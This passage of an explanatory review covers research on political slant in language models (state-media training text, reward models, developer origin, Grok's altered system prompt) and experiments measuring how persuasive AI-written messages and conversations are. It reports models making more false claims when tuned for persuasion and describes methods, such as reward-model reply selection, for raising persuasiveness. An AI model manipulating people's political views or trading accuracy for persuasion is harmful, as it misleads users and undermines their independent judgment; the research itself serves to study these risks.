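The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other texts had the same but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy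 trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

Text of this kind is common in the data that companies are likely to train models on. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, for long overlaps with articles that the state had scripted or distributed through an official app. They found matches in 1.64 percent of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in the collection.

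The training data of commercial models is secret, but what the models have memorised can be tested. When given the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases.

If a model draws mostly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of each prompt. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that did not concern China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. Larger models showed a bigger gap. An LLM judge picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 73 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o.

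Waight and colleagues also studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Compared with answers in English, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. The team replicated this result and the Chinese-English gap on the newest models available when the article came out.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from the rest in other ways. The Llama experiment shows causation, but in a small model whose training ended with a concentrated batch of one kind of text. Together, the results make training text a plausible reason why models from different companies shift in similar ways when the language changes, since they learn from many of the same web pages. Amayuelas and colleagues could not check this because they had no access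 to the models' training data. They compared their neutral points with public attitudes in the World Values Survey and found no significant match on any topic, but 16 languages are too few to rule out a match.

Territorial disputes show the effect of language more plainly. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including the Aegean islands and Kashmir. When the countries in a dispute speak different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Translating the question changed their positions more effectively than any other method the researchers tried, including giving the models arguments for the opposing side.

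### Reward models trained to prefer true statements

Post-training could add its own slant through the reward model, which scores candidate answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) first tested three existing open reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for the test, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

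People's preferences might themselves lean left, so the researchers trained new reward models on four collections of true and false statements, which should be politically neutral. The statements covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The researchers removed the few examples with political content and trained models of three sizes on each collection. Eleven of the 12 reward models still preferred left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

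The preference varied by topic. Each number in the table is the overall lean that Fulay and colleagues estimated plus their adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
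| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The reward models trained on human preferences showed their strongest political lean on climate change, where those trained on true statements leaned only slightly. The models trained on true statements leaned furthest left on labour unions and preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

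The cause remains unknown. False statements and right-leaning statements may share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which an LLM had written, but not for the other three collections. The underlying models may also have learned associations between truth and politics from raw text before the researchers trained them.

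This experiment shows that a company can introduce a political lean while training for a goal as innocuous as accuracy. It does not show that left-leaning opinions are truer, because the reward models were trained on collections of statements about subjects such as chemistry and then scored opinions about unions, which resemble nothing in those collections. The size of the effect in today's chatbots is uncertain, because the models were small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and companies combine many training goals.

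### Developer and country of origin

Companies choose the training text, the people who rate answers and the rules those people follow, so a model might reflect its developer's surroundings. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgments in the descriptions. The judgments varied with the region a model came from and, for the same model, with the language used. American models differed from one another on progressive values, while Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

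The clearest differences by country concern China. In IssueBench, models disagreed most about China's internet restrictions and its political system. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was often neutral about the restrictions and mostly positive about the political system, while models from American developers leaned negative on both. On the other issues, Qwen was nearly indistinguishable from the American models. Alali and colleagues found that only DeepSeek sided with China's government on all five questions about its policies, including those on Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Gemini and the French model Mistral also supported Chinese rule in Tibet, and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands.

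These differences could come from Chinese training text or from companies' later choices, including those required by Chinese regulation. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured China only after post-training, which suggests that the later choices matter. The state-media experiments show that training text can have a similar effect without any such choice, even in an American company's model. Both mechanisms probably operate in Chinese models, but no study here measures their relative effects.

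Refusals are a weaker sign of national origin. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus declined 100 of 6,720 requests, 90 of them requests to argue against a position. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, declined 35, including 33 requests to argue against a position. Refusals by Cohere's Aya were almost as concentrated on such requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini refused 366 times, far more often than either Chinese model. None of the 14 topics was specifically about China, so these figures cannot show how Chinese models treat subjects that are sensitive for their government. On those subjects, the studies by Röttger and by Alali and their colleagues found favourable answers more often than refusals.

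Refusals can also create slant when they affect only one side. Abboud and colleagues found that some models treated countries unevenly largely because they declined a task, or rejected the premise of an invented scenario, for one country but not the other. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.5 122B and MiniMax M2.7, were the least even-handed of the seven tested, each scoring about 5 on a scale where 15 is worst. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was close behind at 4.5, so the developer's country is a poor predictor here.

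### Instructions in the system prompt

A developer can also change a chatbot's politics without any training. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its system prompts. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission as an example of direct control over a model, as opposed to the indirect influence of state media.

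The episode isolates the effect of the system prompt unusually well, because the political content appeared suddenly in a product already in use and the company traced it to one edit. Users noticed because the replies were irrelevant to their questions. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa, or that changed which facts the replies gave first, would have been much harder to notice.

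An instruction about one subject doesn't necessarily change a model's general lean. A few months after the South Africa episode, Americans rated Grok's answers as the most left-leaning of the major models, despite Musk's public campaign against "woke" AI. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a broader instruction to be neutral and found that it reduced perceived slant across many topics.

### Slant or accuracy

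Some of the measured lean may reflect accuracy. If the evidence on a question favours one side, a model that reports the evidence will agree more often with the party that accepts it. For example, human activity is warming the planet, so a chatbot that took a position midway between a party that accepts this and a party that doubts it would misinform its users. Any test that puts zero halfway between the parties will record the correct answer as slant, and trying to remove that slant could make the model worse. Hall recalls in his essay that when Gemini was asked in 2024 whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, it replied that it was up to each person to decide.

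The best argument against this is that much of the lean concerns questions that evidence cannot settle. Facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions bear on the death penalty, but they do not determine how to weigh retribution against mercy. There is also no correct answer about gender-inclusive language, on which GPT-4o mini consistently took one side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions about conflicting values. Democrats also saw a left lean in the answers, so it is hard to explain the perceived lean as conservatives mistaking facts for bias.

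The accuracy argument works for narrow factual claims, but it does not explain most of the lean in these studies. Even climate change involves both facts and values. Science has established that emissions cause warming, but how fast to cut them and who should pay depend on how people value present costs against future harm. The uneven climate pairs in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues were about environmental policies, and IssueBench used "the reduction of carbon emissions", so both measured positions on policy more than acceptance of the science.

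The experiment with reward models supports the accuracy argument less than it first appears to. The models trained on truth leaned only slightly left on climate change, and much further left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about whose interests should count. If the lean arose because the left is right about the facts, the lean on climate change should have been one of the strongest.

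A better test would separate the factual and evaluative parts of each topic, then check the factual parts against evidence and the evaluative parts for balance. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall plan to collect ratings on questions where the facts are clear. Hall suspects that some people will see bias in an answer simply because it has a factual tone.

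## Experiments with single written messages

In the simplest persuasion experiments, each participant reads one text and then rates a policy or a claim. Because researchers control exactly what each person reads, they can compare writers, models and topics more easily than in experiments that use conversations.

### Policy messages and propaganda articles

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments conducted with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of about 200 words in favour of it, and rated it again. The control group instead read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing.

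In two of the experiments, some participants instead read messages written by lay people, who had the same instructions as the model and could win $100 for the most persuasive message. Others read a machine-written message that a person had picked as the most promising of five. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Policy | Machine-written | Written by lay people | Machine-written, picked by a person |
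|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The differences between machine-written messages and those by lay writers are small enough to be due to chance. Machine-written messages that a person had picked did about 0.9 points better than the rest, a difference just short of statistical significance.

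In the first two experiments, the machine-written messages moved strong Democrats about five points more than strong Republicans. None of the messages argued for a conservative policy, so this difference does not show that Democrats are easier to persuade in general.

About 94 percent of the people who read a machine-written message about the weapons ban thought a human had written it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which such labels made no difference, so telling these readers that a machine wrote the message might not have mattered.

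In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found effects that look much larger. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that were probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the original's main claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 percent of those who read the original.

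A 19-point gain in the share of people who agree is not comparable with a 3-point gain on a scale of support. The claims also differed in kind. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US border with Mexico. Few Americans have a firm opinion about that, and the article may be all they have read about it, whereas most have heard many arguments about gun control.

With a little human help, GPT-3's articles became about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of its 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6 percent. Better-written instructions and examples raised it to 46.4 percent. With those instructions and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, but Goldstein and colleagues identified the best articles from readers' responses. A propagandist would have to guess which articles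 were best or run a survey, and the highest of three scores is partly due to luck.

### Larger models and diminishing returns

If larger models persuade better, results from GPT-3 understate what a campaign could do with newer ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They measured size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Of their 24 models, 22 were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two were the frontier models GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

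Companies post-train their models differently, which could obscure the effect of model size, so the researchers gave all the open models the same post-training on 10,000 examples. Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans each read one of these 720 messages, a human-written message or nothing, and rated their support for the position argued in the messages from 0 to 100.

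A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points for each doubling in size. Returns to size therefore diminish, since growing from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters adds the same 0.9 points as growing from 1 billion to 2 billion but takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 was not significantly less persuasive than either frontier model.

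Predictions for larger models depend on which curve the researchers fit to the data. The logarithmic curve predicts that a model ten times the size of the frontier models would gain another 2.9 points. The best-fitting curve, which flattens sooner, predicts a gain of less than 1 point, and a power law predicts perhaps 5 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues used each curve to predict the persuasiveness of a model they had left out, the average errors were 1.40 for the best-fitting curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. Other measures of fit favour the flatter curve more clearly, but the evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence that small models were nearly as persuasive as large ones.

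Much of the advantage of larger models seems to come from completing the task more reliably. A very small model told to argue for abolishing the Electoral College might write garbled English, go off topic or defend the Electoral College. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing the right side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or less were not persuasive at all, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. After the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness.

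The frontier models already scored a perfect 3 for basic competence, so if competence explains larger models' advantage, increasing size further cannot add much. However, the researchers did not assign competence at random, and larger models may also be better in ways that nobody scored. The researchers also had not trained any of the models to persuade, so the results do not set an upper limit on how persuasive a model trained for that purpose could be.

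After accounting for model size, persuasive effects varied more between messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than between models (1.0 points). A campaign might therefore gain more by testing several messages from one model than by switching to another model.

The effect also varied by issue. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reports a standard deviation of 2.3 points between issues. If the effects follow a bell curve, an average-sized model would move opinion by between 3.5 and 8.1 points on about two thirds of issues. Messages against affirmative action had a relatively small effect, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Messages for privatising more of veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, which also increased more with model size. One possible reason is that people are easier to persuade on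 issues they have thought less about. The proportional gain from model size may still be similar across issues, since adding 1 point to an effect of 8 and adding half a point to an effect of 4 are both increases of one eighth.

### Messages tailored to the reader

A campaign could also have a model write a different message for each voter. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten personal attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party, and had GPT-4 write messages on the spot. Participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their attributes, a message tailored to attributes they did not have, a generic message, or, in the control group, nothing. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

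| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the generic message on any issue, and they were significantly less persuasive on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to did not help. No message worked on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of the groups it was writing for.

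Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They tailored advertisements to openness to experience, a personality trait that reflects how much people seek out new things. In each of four studies, 440 to 804 people in Britain rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. Two studies used real Facebook advertisements, and the other two used advertisements that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people with high or low openness.

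People gave lower ratings to advertisements that did not match their personality. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 in the two studies of real advertisements, but by only 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result was not quite statistically significant.

The two studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues compared advertisements that matched the reader with ones that did not, and did not test a generic advertisement. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that correctly tailored messages about NATO were more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones, though the difference across all four issues could be due to chance. The two results could therefore both be right if messages tailored to someone else are less persuasive than a good generic message, and correctly tailored messages are no more persuasive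 than a generic one.

The teams also measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues used ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, but people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. They defend this measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. They estimate that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, but they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, whether or not they change their opinion.

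Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages influenced readers more when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Teeny and Matz later argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no effect from tailoring to simple demographics. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can obtain such data, unlike personality scores. This is a good answer for campaigns, but a chatbot company may hold months of a user's conversations, from which it could perhaps infer personality.

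In two further experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that tailored messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which supports Hackenburg and Margetts's finding.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that presented itself as American news but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a slant, which became clear because they accidentally published parts of their instructions. One article was published with a stray note saying that it took a cynical tone toward the US government and NATO.

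Across 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The researchers excluded the two months before the switch from this comparison because the site had slowed down then, which would have exaggerated the increase.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the share *p* of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when an article covers one topic and rises as it spreads over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is imperfect evidence that the site became broader, because individual articles can mix more topics even if the site as a whole covers the same ones. The site did start using a wider range of sources, including Fox News, and it wrote more about guns and crime even after the researchers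 accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested the persuasiveness of ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

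The operators thus published more with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. They may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff or budget, which a before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out. They may also have cared little how persuasive an ordinary article was. Most articles probably served to make the site look genuine so that it could spread a dozen or so invented stories, including one about Ukraine's president buying yachts.

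### Machine and human writers compared

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies included those by Bai and colleagues and by Goldstein and colleagues. On average, models were 0.02 SD more persuasive than people (margin of error −0.05 to 0.09). An earlier version by the same team, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and found a difference of 0.01.

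This does not prove that models and people are equally persuasive. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error runs from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of models. The lay writers in the experiments by Bai and colleagues moved opinion by 2.4 to 3.4 points in total, so a 2.3-point difference would be large.

About three quarters of the variation among the averaged results reflects real differences rather than chance. Neither the model, the topic nor the format (a single message or a conversation) explained these differences alone. Together they explained 82 percent of the variation between studies, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that an analysis with this many factors and only 12 results may be fitting noise.

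The human writers whose messages were compared with the models' also differ in skill. Bai and colleagues used lay writers. The 24-model study used ten messages that had worked in earlier research, and none of the models was significantly more persuasive than these. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuasion experts on polarised US issues in an experiment with 4,955 people, and found GPT-4's messages about as persuasive as the experts'.

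### What one forced reading can show

Like other survey experiments, these measured the immediate reactions of paid participants. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although Bai and colleagues cite evidence that this is uncommon in online survey experiments.

The choice of issues and participants probably also raised the effects. For the 24-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues on which earlier messages had measurably changed opinions and neither party's average view was extreme. Bai and colleagues excluded people whose support for the smoking ban was already above 95. These choices are sensible for comparing writers, because good and bad messages can't be told apart on a topic where nobody changes their mind. But they make the average effect a poor predictor of the effect on an arbitrary issue.

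Experiments in which each person reads one text on a topic could also understate what a campaign can achieve, because a campaign can reach the same person many times. DC Weekly's clearest gain from its language model was in the number of articles. How much that extra output matters depends on whether a tenth article on the same theme still moves readers or only the first does, which these experiments don't measure.

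## Experiments with conversations about policy issues

In a conversation, a chatbot can answer the objections a person raises and provide evidence when asked, whereas the writer of a static message has to guess which argument will move the reader. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest test of how much conversation adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 19 models argued for 707 positions on British political issues.

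Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 42,357 different people, all UK adults who take paid surveys on the website Prolific. The study's headline figure of 76,977 participants is higher because the researchers counted people once for each experiment they completed.

Participants rated one position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and explained their view in writing at the start. The positions covered topics from immigration to public sector pay and were balanced between liberal and conservative. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

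Conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across conditions. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed the key results. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after random assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions, but counting them as having kept their original opinions also made little difference.

The researchers also randomised which model a participant talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it had information about the participant, and which strategy it was instructed to use. The table shows the gain from each change, in percentage points on the opinion scale, beside the persuasive effect without that change.

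| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times the training compute (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
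| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word text by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 points on top of 6.1 is closer to 48 percent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller study, had found no such advantage. Part of the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found may come from longer exposure alone, because the text takes about a minute to read, a conversation lasted nine minutes, and no group read a text for that long.

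### Model size and post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training on raw text. Compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. The smallest model, a version of Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok 3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, or about 64,000 times as many.

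Across the 17 models without extra persuasion training, the effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 2.13. The fitted line has the form

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute),

so doubling the compute adds about half a point. In the earlier study of single messages, a curve that flattened out had fitted best. Here a curve that was free to bend did not predict the results significantly better than the straight line, so these conversations show no sign of a ceiling within the range tested.

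The commercial models fit the line poorly. The slope was 1.83 points for the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically, but 0.32 for the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, with a margin of error that included zero. GPT-4.5 probably took over five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 about twelve times as much. Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3.

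The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 8.6 points. Both versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference must come mostly from OpenAI's post-training, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which changes were responsible. Across all conditions in the third experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The fitted line predicts a gain of 1.6 points from ten times the compute of the largest models in the study and 3.2 points from a hundred times, so seven months of changes to one product increased persuasiveness slightly more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to. This prediction extends the line well beyond the data, and for commercial models it relies on outside estimates of compute.

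Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained some open models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Choosing among replies worked better. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, the unmodified chatbot drafted several replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

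According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, always sending the best of several drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably because a small model's drafts vary in quality. Some are nearly as good as a frontier model's and some are poor, so choosing the best one makes up for most of the model's weakness. Commercial models write more consistent drafts, which would explain why they gained only 0.6 points.

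Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment only partly supports this. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants. A small group working only with open models would have neither GPT-4o nor those conversations, and the study did not test whether a small reward model would work as well.

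### Personal details and instructed strategies

In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also used personal details such as age, party and trust in AI to train the models and choose replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring static messages. In this much larger sample, the effect is distinguishable from zero, but it is only about 5 percent of what the models achieved without personal details.

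Responding to the individual may still be useful. Even a chatbot that starts with no information about someone learns a good deal over seven turns, so the experiments measured only the benefit of having information before the conversation.

The strategy mattered more. The simplest of eight instructions told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to:

- present facts and evidence;
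- tell stories;
- stress that people like the participant agree with the position;
- connect the position to the participant's moral values, which researchers call moral reframing;
- draw out the participant's own views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing;
- use rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament.

The last instruction described all of these and let the model choose.

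Instructing the model to give facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from the simplest instruction. The next-best strategy beat the simplest instruction by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than giving the model no persuasion strategy.

Human canvassers have succeeded with both techniques, and Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the techniques as LLMs carried them out. People may find a chatbot less empathic than a person, which would hurt deep canvassing most. A conversation of at most ten turns also leaves little room to listen before arguing. Later tests did not reproduce the factual approach's lead in some newer models.

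### Information density

To find out why the factual instruction worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in each conversation. In an argument for a rent cap, "rents here rose 8 percent last year" would count and "everyone deserves a home" would not. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

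Strategies that led to more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 across the eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. With the factual instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions in the study, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

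Facts may well persuade people, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. Telling a model to give evidence is likely to change other things too.

Suppose one chatbot argues for the rent cap with 20 statistics in long, orderly replies, while another asks questions and tells a tenant's story in short replies. If the first persuades more people, the statistics may be the reason, but it may also have sounded more expert or spent more of the conversation arguing. Separating these explanations would require conversations that differ in the number of claims but match in length, tone and structure. The correlation also rests on only eight strategies, so its uncertainty range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

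The results for reward models suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. In the open models, choosing replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, but the persuasive effect rose by 2.32 points. Most of that gain must have another source, such as better arguments or a better choice of claims.

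Two other findings give some further support for the role of information. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned were related to persuasion in much the same way as the claim counts. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers randomly paired people with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. Coached human experts could tie with the AI when it was limited to human speed and message length. This is consistent with the idea that LLMs have an advantage because they can quickly produce a lot of relevant material, although a length limit restricts stories and reassurance as much as facts.

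### The accuracy cost

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On the sample that the professional fact-checkers also rated, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

The share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. The table compares the factual instruction with the other strategies for the two most persuasive models.

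| Model | Accurate claims, factual instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other changes also lowered accuracy. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the open models' share by 2.2 points. More capable commercial models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The share was about 13 points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

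These figures show that settings that made a model more persuasive also made it state more falsehoods, but not that false claims persuade better than true ones. The falsehoods could be a side effect of producing so many claims, and the researchers found some evidence for this. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one large open model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive than the ordinary factual instruction did. This test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

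The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff led much of the research, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*. A model that must keep producing claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. GPT-4o's figures are consistent with this. With the factual instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, so 25 claims would include about 15 true and 10 false. Without it, 78 percent were accurate, so 10 claims would include about 8 true and 2 false. The instruction therefore gave people roughly twice as many true statements and about five times as many false ones.

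When the researchers trained open models to imitate persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same. The method therefore offers little to a campaign that wants a more persuasive model, but the result suggests that a developer could reduce a model's falsehoods without making it less persuasive.

### Combined effects and persistence

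Someone who wanted to persuade as many people as possible would combine the best language model, instruction and training. To estimate how persuasive this would be, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the effect of each combination. They used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, then measured how much opinion had changed in them. The prediction for each conversation came from a statistical model fitted to other conversations, so luck did not inflate the result as it could for the best propaganda articles.

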